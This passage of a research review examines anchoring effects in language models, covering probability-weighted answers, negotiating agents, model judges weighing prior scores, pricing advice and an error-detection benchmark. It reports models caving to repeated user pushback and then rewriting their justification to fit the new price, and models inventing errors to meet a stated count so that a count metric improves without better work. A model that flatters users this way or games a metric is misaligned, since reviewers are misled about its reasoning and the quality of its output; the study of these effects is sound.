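Suppose only three answers are possible: 20%, 40% and 60%. After a low anchor, the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the probability-weighted average is 34%. After a high anchor, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and the average is 39%. The average is five points higher after the high anchor, but someone who always took the most likely answer would see no effect, because that answer is 20% both times.

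*Anchors in the Machine* applied this method to six small open-weight models, using prompts that resemble Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. One prompt describes a spinner that stops at 10 or 65, asks whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that number, and then asks for a guess. Other prompts ask about South American, English-speaking, French-speaking and European Union countries. Each question also appears with a second pair of anchors, again 55 points apart. The original question about African countries served only as a check, because the models' training data might have included descriptions of that experiment.

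For each prompt, the study calculated the log-probability of all 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1, and took the weighted average:

average answer = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + 100 × p₁₀₀

Here p₂₀, for example, is the probability of answering 20%. Five questions with two pairs of anchors each gave ten comparisons per model, or 60 in all. In 58 of them, the average answer was higher after the higher anchor.

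The shift ranged from 12 to 36 points in Gemma-2B and from 13 to 29 in Falcon-RW-1B. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M also moved upward every time, but never by more than 14 points. The anchors barely affected Phi-2 on some questions, with shifts as small as 1.5 points, but moved it by 12 on another.

Llama-2-7B was the least predictable model. On the question about EU countries, where the correct answer is about 14%, its average answer was 30.9% after an anchor of 30 and 84.2% after an anchor of 85, so it nearly repeated the anchor each time. It also produced both reversals, on two other questions where its average was 4 and 6 points lower after the higher anchor than after the lower one.

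The study also ranks the models by a combined sensitivity score, but this ranking can mislead readers about which models showed anchoring. GPT-Neo-125M comes last with a negative score, even though all ten of its shifts were upward, because the score also reflects how much the anchor text adds on average to the log-probabilities of the 101 answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, that contribution was usually smaller for the high anchor. An anchor can make high answers more likely relative to low ones without making the whole set of answers more likely, so the contribution is weak evidence of whether the model's estimate went up or down.

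These results are some of the clearest evidence of a consistent upward pull, and they do not depend on chance differences between sampled answers. But the models were weak and had little knowledge to counter the anchor. GPT-2's average answers all lay between 37% and 59%, whichever group of countries the question was about. A model that considered every answer equally likely would average 50%. The prompts also stated each anchor twice, first as the result of a spin or similar event and again in the comparison question, so we can't tell from the study whether a random number alone would have shifted the answers.

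### Anchors in a negotiation

An anchor can also influence what an agent does. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate the prices of 161 items from classified ads, with one model selling and the other buying. In one condition, they told the seller to use the anchoring effect by opening with a price above its target. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic. Each condition included 322 negotiations.

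To compare items of different value, the researchers converted each final price to a score for the buyer. The score is 1 if the buyer pays its target price and 0 if it pays the highest price they assumed it would accept. When the seller used the tactic, the average score fell from −0.04 to −0.41 for GPT-4o, from 0.20 to −0.34 for GPT-4, from 0.42 to −0.21 for Llama 3 and from 0.02 to −0.39 for Qwen2.5. Telling the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the loss.

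One negotiation was over an apartment. The seller wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. On this scale, a fall of 0.4 means the buyer pays about $290 more. The seller opened at $2,550 without the tactic, and the agents settled on $2,150. The seller opened at $2,750 with the tactic, and they settled on $2,450.

The example also suggests that the opening price was not the only cause. The opening price rose by $200, but the final price rose by $300, because the seller came down by $400 in the first negotiation and by $300 in the second. The instruction to use anchoring may have made the seller concede less throughout. To isolate the anchor's effect, the researchers would have needed to change the opening price without changing the seller's instructions. An opening price is also evidence of what a seller will accept, so a buyer that takes it into account is not necessarily making a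 mistake.

In 32 of 50 sampled negotiations between GPT-4o agents, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had used anchoring, even though prices were higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that talking the seller down from a high price looks like a success to the buyer. Asking an agent how a negotiation went is therefore a poor way to detect anchoring.

They also tested two reasoning models as buyers against the same sellers the ordinary models had faced. The table shows how far the buyer's average score fell when the seller used the tactic.

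| Buyer | Buyer not told of the tactic | Buyer told of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less than its base model, Qwen2.5, with or without a warning about the anchoring tactic. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o only with the warning, so the paper's general claim that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring holds without qualification only for QwQ. Both reasoning models also negotiated better prices than their counterparts when the seller did not use the tactic, so a low final price alone does not show that a buyer resisted the anchor.

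### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these results come from models that are now old, small or both. The exceptions are in a more recent study by Jhang, which took 30 of its 50 main questions from SynAnchors. When the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, the small model Qwen3-8B still had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors did. This is the strongest result in favor of the distortion view, because the prompt showed that the number was irrelevant. The index was only 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, and was also small for GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

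The low indices do not prove that newer models resist irrelevant numbers. Jhang's preliminary screening flagged GPT-6.1 for already knowing the true answers, but it could not already know the right rating for a new report or a risky plan. The small models may be a better guide to those cases than their age suggests, but factual questions alone cannot show whether they are.

The evidence is also weakest for plainly irrelevant numbers, which are the ones this view is about. They had much smaller effects on the stronger models. The largest and most consistent shifts in those models came from forecasts by named people, opening prices and comparison questions, all of which a model could reasonably treat as information.

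Unlike the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, none of these experiments showed a model an earlier score for the work it was judging. A prior score differs from a forecast of the temperature in Ottawa because a model judge can read the work and assess it directly.

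## The view that models are using the information they have

People usually have a reason for putting a number in a prompt. A prior score usually comes from a grader that examined the work, and a suggested price usually comes from someone who knows the product. A model that shifts its answer toward such a number may be using it the way a careful person uses a second opinion. On this view, the shift is a mistake only if it is larger or smaller than the number's reliability justifies.

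This view treats anchoring in models as sensible because the number is evidence. The resource-saving account of human anchoring also treats the effect as sensible, but on the grounds that further thought isn't worth the effort. To test whether models are responding sensibly to evidence, we need to know how large a sensible shift would be.

### How much weight a score deserves

Suppose a model judge has formed its own rating of an answer and also sees a prior score for it. Both numbers are estimates of the answer's true quality, and both contain some error. The judge can combine them:

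combined rating = w × prior score + (1 − w) × own rating

Here w is the weight on the prior score, between 0 and 1. If neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the variance (average squared error) of the combined rating is:

w² × score variance + (1 − w)² × own variance

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives w × score variance = (1 − w) × own variance, and solving for w gives:

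w = (1/score variance) ÷ (1/score variance + 1/own variance)

Statisticians call 1/variance the precision of an estimate, so each estimate counts in proportion to its precision.

Take a judge whose own rating is 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. The prior score is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so its precision is 1. The weight on the prior score is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the combined rating is:

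0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.76

If the acceptance mark is 4.0, this judge should reject an answer it would have accepted on its own reading. The gain in accuracy is small, since the standard deviation falls only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

If the judge has information that a score is random, the score has no precision as an estimate of quality, so its weight is 0. The weight approaches 1 when the judge has almost no other information about the answer, because the judge's own estimate then has a precision near 0.

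The weight is also this judge's anchoring index. If the prior score were 4.0 instead of 2.0, the combined rating would be 4.16, which gives an index of (4.16 − 3.76) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.2. An index above 0 therefore doesn't prove bias when the anchor is informative. The index of 0.36 from the wheel of fortune would be right for a source whose typical error was about 1.3 times the participant's own, but it is far too high for a wheel, which gives no information about the answer.

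### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that both numbers describe the same thing, but in the case that opened this report, the 2.0 belonged to an earlier draft. Suppose revisions raise scores by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The old score then predicts 3.0 for the new draft, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a precision of 0.5. Its weight falls to 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.11, and the combined rating is 4.07, which passes. A judge that treats the old score as a score for the new draft would reject the new draft.

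Independent errors are also a strong assumption, because two graders built on the same model may both overrate a confident tone or miss the same bug. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 between the errors lowers the best weight on the prior score from 0.2 to 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5 the best weight is zero, so the judge should ignore the score even though it is informative on its own.

The judge must also form its own rating before the score can affect it. If it sees the 2.0 before rating the answer, its "own" rating may already be 3.76. Combining that rating with the 2.0 again gives 3.41, which counts the score twice. A language model receives the score and the answer in one context, so this double counting is hard to rule out.

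Finally, the judge needs an accurate estimate of how large its own errors are. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that a model's resistance to anchors follows its confidence rather than its accuracy. A judge that estimates the standard deviation of its errors as 0.25 when it is really 0.5 would give the prior score a weight of only 0.06. This low weight would make the judge look independent but reduce its accuracy.

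### Known facts and invented quantities

If models weigh a given number against the information they have, the anchoring effect should vanish on questions they can answer and be nearly total on questions they have no information about. Joy Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports both results for gpt-oss-120B. The effect vanished on general knowledge questions and was nearly total on questions about invented commodities, which the model could not have learned about in training.

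The median anchoring index was 0.000 on general knowledge in all six versions of the test, but ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities. The versions differed in the personality that the prompt assigned to the model and in whether the prompt announced a study of anchoring bias. The index on invented quantities was slightly higher with the announcement. Telling the model to be skeptical and independent-minded made little difference. Without the announcement, the index was 0.90 with this personality and 0.95 with none.

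Bose at first called the pattern mechanical because it hardly depended on what the prompt said about the study. But the anchor was the only information available about the invented commodities, so repeating it may also have been rational. The model also didn't copy every number it was given. In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the anchor was implausibly small and the model's estimate was many orders of magnitude higher.

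These results fit the formula, but they also fit a much cruder rule, in which the model answers correctly if it can and otherwise repeats the number in the prompt. The formula and the rule give different results when a model has partial knowledge. In the worked example, the formula gives an index of 0.2, while the cruder rule gives either 0 or 1. Bose's design allows for questions of graded difficulty, but the study did not include any, and it tested anchoring on only one model.

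A model that reviews work has more information than a model asked about an invented commodity, because it can inspect the work. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested six models on passages containing errors, and some prompts stated how many errors a passage contained. A false low number reliably changed the counts of all six models. A false high number did so for the four GPT and Claude models but not for the two Gemini models.

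Following a stated count may be reasonable for a model that often misses errors, but these models don't appear to have weighed the count carefully against the text. The two Gemini models kept undercounting even when the prompt gave them the true number, so they made too little use of information that would have helped. GPT-5.4 and both Claude models followed the stated number closely, even when the passage contradicted it.

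### Suggested prices and their sources

Setting a price for a new product is another task in which a model has useful information but no known answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to act as a senior pricing strategist and recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target profit margin and the prices of competing shirts, including a range of $40 to $95 for the shirt's own category. In 1,000 runs without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

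The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "An intern on the team suggested $52 to be the right price." They varied the price and the source, and ran each combination 300 times. The table gives anchoring indices, which they calculated from the average shifts after suggestions about 20% below and above each model's median ($52 and $78 for Claude, $47 and $70 for GPT).

| Source of the suggestion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
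|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Unnamed consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Direct manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "A previous analysis" | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both models moved least toward the intern's number and most toward McKinsey's, as expected if they were using information about the source. The numbers were the same for every source, so a pull from the number alone cannot explain the differences. The experiment has no correct price, so it cannot show whether 0.63 is the right weight for a consultant's unexplained suggestion.

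The unattributed "previous analysis" had nearly as much influence as McKinsey. Model judges often receive prior scores this way, with no indication of who produced them or how. If the same tendency holds for ratings, models may treat an anonymous score as fairly authoritative.

Models do not always respond to reliability this way. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Gemma-4-31B almost ignored the reliability labels on search results. A familiar description such as "intern" may be easier for a model to use than a reliability number, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

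### Implausible suggestions and thinner briefs

Implausible prices influenced both models less. Averaged over all seven sources, the index was 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT when suggestions were 20% from the median, and 0.14 and 0.41 when they were about 55% from it. Between $10, below the cost of making the shirt, and $160, far above prices in its category, the index was 0.04 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT.

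The simple formula does not predict this decline, because it applies the same weight at any distance. With a weight of 0.45, a suggestion of $1,000 would move Claude's price from $65 to about $486, but its average recommendation rose by only 48 cents. A sensible advisor who hears that a T-shirt should cost $1,000 concludes that the source is confused and stops trusting it. The decline therefore supports the broader idea that models assess the number.

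GPT dismissed absurd prices less thoroughly. The $1,000 suggestion raised its average recommendation by $5.55, and by $9.46 when it came from a colleague. The number itself may not have caused all of this increase. When the suggestion was $58, GPT's own median, its average rose from $56.97 to $60.52. A pull toward $58 cannot raise the average above $58, so some other part of the sentence containing the suggestion must have raised it. The baseline prompt left out that whole sentence, so it is not a matched control, but this does not affect the indices in the table.

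One finding goes against this view. A model with less information should be less sure of its own price and so give more weight to a suggested one. Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeated the experiment with two vaguer briefs. The first replaced exact costs and margins with ranges, and the second left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring a customer. The suggested prices and their sources had largely the same influence as before. However, the second brief still included the unit costs and the prices of competing shirts. Those may be the facts that matter most for choosing a price, in which case the model was not much less informed than before.

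### When the suggestion comes after the answer

A model that weighs evidence should reach about the same price whether it receives a suggestion before or after giving its first answer, because the brief, the suggested price and the source are the same. Claude behaved very differently in the two cases.

In this part of the experiment, the model first recommended a price on its own. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and named the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt that price, the user repeated the suggestion up to four more times, each time more insistently.

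| Suggested price | Claude: adopted when suggested at the start | Claude: adopted after one challenge | Claude: adopted after up to five | GPT: adopted after one challenge | GPT: adopted after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| About 20% below median | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| About 20% above median | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
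| About 55% above median | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The question "Are you sure?" carries some information because it implies that the user has doubts, but those doubts seem unlikely to justify a rise in adoption from 15% to 98%. Source credibility had been the best evidence that Claude was weighing the suggestions, yet the source had little effect on Claude once the suggestion came as a challenge. GPT continued to distinguish between sources.

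When the suggestion was $100 or $160, Claude's answers split into two groups, one exactly at the suggested price and the other within $2 of the original recommendation. If Claude had taken a weighted average of the two prices, its answers would have fallen between them. Averaging the answers can hide this split. If 64% of the answers are $100 and the rest stay near $65, the average is about $87, which looks like a compromise even though almost no answer is near it. Researchers can't tell the two patterns apart using an anchoring index calculated from averages, so they need to look at the individual answers to test whether a model is weighing the suggestion.

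Repeating a suggestion adds no evidence either, because the copies all express the same opinion. A judge that mistook five copies of the 2.0 score for five independent scores would raise their combined weight from 0.2 to 5 ÷ (5 + 4), or 0.56, and lower its rating from 3.76 to 2.98. An agent could make this mistake even if nobody pressures it, when its notes, summary and latest tool result all contain the same score.

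Claude's explanations also changed to suit the new price. In one conversation, it recommended $48 as a competitive price for a premium basic shirt. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that price and argued that the materials and warranty made the shirt a luxury product, although the brief had not changed. A reviewer who read only the final justification would find it plausible and see no sign that it came from the intern's number.

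### Numbers the prompt calls irrelevant

The hardest case for this view is a number labelled irrelevant to the question in the prompt. A model should give that number no weight, however little it knows. Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin presented a benchmark called *AnchorBench* at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several kinds of prompt. A model that uses information sensibly should respond to the plausible anchors and ignore the irrelevant ones.

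Stronger models come fairly close to ignoring numbers that carry no information. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that unrelated numbers affected few of the answers from its two reasoning models, and gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of just 0.04 when Jhang described the anchor as random. The same model doesn't resist all anchors, since Bose found an index near 1 when it estimated invented quantities. However, its low index in Jhang's test may be because it already knew the answers to the factual questions. An experiment with invented quantities and anchors described as random would show whether the description matters when the model can't already know the answer.

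Jhang has related evidence from questions without a correct answer. Models judged which of two everyday options was better for someone. The prompt said either that a random process had made one option the default or that an independent adviser had studied the person's circumstances and recommended it. The adviser's recommendation moved the average judgment by more than 5 percentage points in all six model set-ups, while several of the shifts toward the random default were small. The models were responding to labels on options, not numbers, but they distinguished an informed source from an arbitrary one.

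Qwen3-8B is the clearest counterexample. Its index was about 0.95 for numbers described as random, which is the weight the formula would give to a nearly perfect source. The best defense is that the description was not quite true, since every anchor was within a factor of about 1.5 of the correct answer. A model that doubted the description because the number looked about right would often have improved its estimate by copying it. There is no evidence that Qwen3-8B reasoned this way, and it seems more likely that a small model just followed the number. Testing with anchors from a real random-number generator would settle the question, because copying them would not improve the estimate.

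The prior scores in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues had the opposite problem, since they were random but labeled as evaluations. Given that label, it was reasonable for a judge to give the scores some weight, but doing so made its ratings worse.

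## The view that test design and instruction following explain most of it

Anchoring tests measure whether a model's answer changes when a number appears in the prompt. The number may have influenced the model's judgment, but the model may also have copied it or treated it as an instruction. If a prompt states that a text contains exactly six errors and asks for all of them, a model that lists six may just be following the instruction.

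A grader whose prompt includes the line "Prior score: 2.0" might return a lower rating because it judges the draft to be worse, because it copies a nearby number in the right format, or because it interprets the prompt as a request for consistent ratings. On this view, copying and instruction following explain many published anchoring effects, and much of the rest depends on the wording, the choice of model or the scoring method. The shifts can still be large, but a shift under one prompt would not reliably predict what happens under another.

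### Early tests with conflicting results

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) reported the first prominent null result in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3 for five effects known from psychology and found all of them except anchoring. They asked for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, so that the model could not have memorized the answer. Each prompt was a few lines of code. In two versions, the code first set one or two variables to the anchor values. In the other two, it first gave one or two other strings with their correct lengths, which served as the anchors. Low anchors were between 10 and 29, and high anchors were between 71 and 90. Each version had 840 prompts.

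| What came before the string | Average estimate after low anchors | Average estimate after high anchors |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Two numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| One other string and its length | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Two other strings and their lengths | 48.9 | 46.3 |

In the first version, the anchor made no difference. In the last two, the estimates moved slightly away from the anchors. The average anchors were about 61 apart, so the third version has an anchoring index of about −0.06.

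The design of the tests makes these results less surprising. An unused variable in code is much like the number on a football jersey, which probably doesn't affect people's estimates either. The other strings gave the model useful information because they showed what a string of a known length looks like. A string that is plainly longer than one of 20 symbols deserves a higher estimate, which may explain why the effect reversed. But Jones and Steinhardt had found a pull toward the anchor in GPT-3 a year earlier, using true statements about quantities, including some about rivers, so whether GPT-3 appeared prone to anchoring depended on the task.

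Later tests disagreed in a similar way about GPT-4o. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a new smartwatch, 20 times after a low number and 20 times after a high one. GPT-4o had an index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 an index of 0.06. On the two-step questions in SynAnchors, GPT-4o's average index was 0.34, and on Lou and Sun's question about the temperature in Ottawa it was 0.96. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a named person's forecast is better evidence than an arbitrary price. But someone who read only one of these studies would get a very different impression of how easily GPT-4o is swayed depending on which one it was.

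The other three models in the smartwatch test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar, gave the same price in every run, whichever anchor they saw. This is evidence against a large anchoring effect, but a test that records only the chosen prices can miss a small one, especially if a model strongly prefers a familiar price such as $299.

### One effect, 2,430 ways to test it

Vaccaro ran every combination of the options below to show how much a researcher's design choices can matter. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message.

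| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Anchor distance | Low, medium or high |
| Delivery of the anchor | In a comparison question, embedded in the text, or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Included or excluded |

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend in a published paper. Anchoring indices across these specifications ran from below zero to above 1, while Vaccaro puts the typical range for people at 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different families, report that all three showed human-like anchoring, and present this as evidence that the finding is robust. Every number in the report would be correct, but most of the other specifications would support a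 different conclusion.

Researchers can find a false anchoring effect without cheating if they try enough prompt wordings. Suppose a number has no effect and a researcher tries 20 wordings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In experiments on people, the cost of recruiting participants limits this kind of search. With a language model, another attempt takes seconds and costs cents, and papers usually don't report the wordings that failed.

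Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to preregister experiments on models, including a record of the prompts and models they tried beforehand. They could also preregister a whole grid, along with a rule for combining the results. Some economists object that preregistration has little point when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that a rerun reproduces only the published design and doesn't reveal the designs the researchers tried and dropped.

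The grid is weaker evidence about anchoring itself. Vaccaro calls it an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect is real. She reports the overall spread but not how much each choice contributed, so we can't tell whether the model, the question or the delivery mattered most. The other two views also predict some of the variation. Incidental numbers have little or no effect on people, and an anchor shouldn't shift the estimate of a model that can already answer correctly. A grid that mixes these cases with comparison questions about unfamiliar quantities should therefore produce some indices near zero and some large ones.

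Part of the spread may be noise, because a narrow gap between the anchors magnifies the effect of chance differences on the index. If two average estimates differ by 5 through chance alone, the index is 0.05 when the anchors are 100 apart and 0.5 when they are 10 apart.

Researchers also choose how to measure the anchor's influence, and two reasonable measures can disagree. In *Anchors in the Machine*, for example, GPT-Neo-125M ranked last for sensitivity although its average answer always rose after the higher anchor.

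### Numbers that act as quotas

The clearest sign of instruction following comes from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*. Its test, ErrorBench, consists of 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked between three and seven errors in each. Six models received every passage with five different prompts, which gave 3,690 responses. One prompt asked whether the text had any grammatical errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three stated that it contained "exactly" a certain number of errors and asked the model to find and list all of them. This number was the annotator's count, two more than that, or two fewer. Every response had to end with the total number of errors found.

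The table shows how far the average reported total was from the annotator's count. The shift is the difference between the results for the two prompts with false numbers, and the index is the shift divided by 4, the distance between those numbers.

| Model | No number stated | Stated number 2 too low | Stated number 2 too high | Shift | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | −1.74 | +2.00 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
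| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | −1.28 | +2.00 | 3.28 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | −1.63 | +1.98 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | −1.68 | +1.85 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.61 | −2.40 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.75 | −3.03 | −2.89 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93% to 100% of their responses, and the Gemini models never did. When the prompt gave no number, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more errors than the annotator had marked, but when the prompt overstated the count by two, it reported exactly the stated number for every passage. If it had weighed the stated number against its own count, it would usually have reported a number between the two.

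The same four models followed the low number less strictly. On average, GPT-5.4 reported 0.7 more errors than the prompt stated, so the text still had some influence on the total.

### Better scores without better proofreading

Some evaluations of error detection check only whether a model reports the right number of errors. ErrorBench includes a score of this kind, called Count-F1:

Count-F1 = 2 × the smaller of the two counts ÷ (reported count + true count)

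Count-F1 is 1 when the model lists as many errors as the annotator marked, even if every item on the model's list is wrong. In one ErrorBench passage, the annotator had marked four errors. With no number in the prompt, GPT-4o found one of them, "theirselves" for "themselves", which gives a Count-F1 of 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.4. When the prompt stated that there were six errors, GPT-4o listed "theirselves" again and added five errors that weren't there. Four were spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was an article before "depression". It found none of the other three real errors, but its Count-F1 doubled to 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.8.

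A model can leave out real errors when the prompt states a low number. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors in another passage when the prompt gave no number, but only two when the prompt stated that there were two. The shorter list omitted the misspelling "intesively", which was on the first list.

The study tested whether a correct number helps models find errors by having them write corrected versions of 83 passages and using software to compare their corrections with those of two annotators. Stating the true number raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average but the score for the corrections by only 0.04. The difference between these gains was statistically reliable for five of the six models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro.

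On the full set of passages, the study used the models' descriptions of errors to score how well they located them. Stating the true number of errors raised GPT-5.4's Count-F1 from 0.58 to 0.99 but left its location score at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's location score rose from 0.28 to 0.51 with the true number, and to 0.56 when the stated number was two too low. All six models scored higher on location with the false low number than with the true one.

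The location score penalizes a false report more heavily than a missed error, so a model with a small quota can benefit from listing only the errors it is surest of. This explanation fits the GPT and Claude models, because the number seems to have controlled how much they reported more than how well they read. It fits the Gemini models less well, since their totals barely changed.

ErrorBench also shows that the ranking of models can depend on the measure. Of the four GPT and Claude models, GPT-4o shifted the most between the low and high false numbers, and GPT-5.4 the least. A second measure, sensitivity, is how far a stated number moved a model from the count it gave without one, divided by the true count. With the low number, GPT-5.4 was by far the most sensitive model, at 1.93, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 had reported so many errors on its own that any of the stated numbers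 lowered its total a lot, and the sensitivity measure counts even a helpful correction as anchoring.

Real evaluations sometimes include similar hints. In a 2024 competition on finding errors in clinical notes, each note contained at most one error, and the GPT-4 baseline's prompt included this fact. One competitor's system also passed along an earlier model's guess about where the error was.

### Anchoring, copying or obeying

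ErrorBench can't show why the totals moved, because several different processes could produce a total close to six when the prompt states that count. The stated count might raise a model's estimate of how many errors the text contains, which would be anchoring. The model might write "6" in the final line because a 6 appeared in the prompt, which would be copying. It might treat "exactly six" as a requirement and keep adding items until it reached six. It could also treat the number as evidence, since people who state an exact count have usually checked.

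The invented errors show that GPT-4o did not simply copy the total in that one case. If it had, it would have listed one error and written "6" underneath. It listed six, so the number affected the list as well as the total. This best fits a model treating the number as a quota, but a model that really expected six errors might also judge correct text to be wrong.

A few changes to the test would help separate these explanations. The prompt could attach the number to a different text, for example by stating that the previous passage contained six errors. The number should then still have some effect if it acts as an anchor, but not if the model was only following instructions. The test could also ask only for a corrected text, which leaves no place to copy a total. Finally, the prompt could invite the model to disagree with the stated number, which should reduce obedience more than it reduces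 anchoring.

The low indices of the Gemini models are equally hard to interpret, because they may reflect a tendency to report few errors rather than resistance to anchors. These models reported too few errors whatever count the prompt stated, and they left out the corrected text in 22 to 68 of the 83 cases under each prompt. A model that strongly tends to report two errors will still report two when the prompt states six, however many errors the text contains.

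*The Long Road to the Same Answer* offers a small piece of evidence against copying. In one condition, the researchers told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. If models merely repeat nearby numbers, restating the anchor just before the answer should increase its effect. Instead, the effect fell slightly on all five anchoring questions, by 0.015 on average, though with only five questions the decrease was not statistically significant.

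The same study also makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to a general habit of playing along with psychology experiments. That habit should have moved the models in the human direction on the other biases too, not just on anchoring.

### The same number with two labels

If test design explains most anchoring effects, changing wording that carries no evidence about the answer should change the results. Jhang partially tests this by keeping the number the same and changing its description. Jhang mainly studied whether asking models for several estimates reduces anchoring, but also collected ordinary single answers. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection.

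Each of the 50 factual questions had one anchor 1.5 times too high and one 1.5 times too low. The prompts labeled these anchors either random or reliable. When the label was "random", the model also had to judge whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. It answered each prompt in a separate call, without seeing the others.

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one, so Jhang's logarithmic index is the logarithm of the ratio between the two estimates, divided by ln(2.25). The table gives the average indices for the single answers, with 95% intervals for the random numbers. The last column shows how often each model answered correctly in a preliminary test without anchors. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort.

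| Model | Number described as random | 95% interval | Number described as reliable | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.09 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.94 to 0.98 | −0.02 | 40% |
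| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.23 to 2.23 | −0.37 | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely responded to a random number but moved almost halfway toward the same number when it came from a reliable source. Claude's index was 0.49, and its estimates after the high anchor were typically about 1.5 times those after the low one. The change in wording produced the effect, but it also changed the evidence, since a reliable source deserves more weight than a random-number generator. The result therefore fits better with the view that models use the number as information than with the view that details of the test explain everything. Instruction following may still have contributed, because mentioning a reliable source seems to invite the model to use it.

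The index of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B is weak support for the claim that irrelevant numbers distort the model's judgment, because its interval includes zero as well as values above 2. When the same numbers came from a reliable source, the index was −0.37, which is hard to explain if the model simply follows any number it sees. The index of 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b is no more certain, because its interval ranges from a strong shift away from the anchor to an almost complete shift toward it.

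A few extreme answers can make intervals this wide. If a model answers one question correctly after the low anchor but answers 1,000 times too high after the high anchor, the index for that question is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2.25), or about 8.5. That mistake adds 0.17 to the average over 50 questions. Small models may make such mistakes more often, for instance by confusing millions with billions.

### Known answers and uncertain nulls

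Jhang formally tested whether random numbers had an effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary test that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests planned for them and only described their results. Jhang had planned no formal tests for Qwen3-8B.

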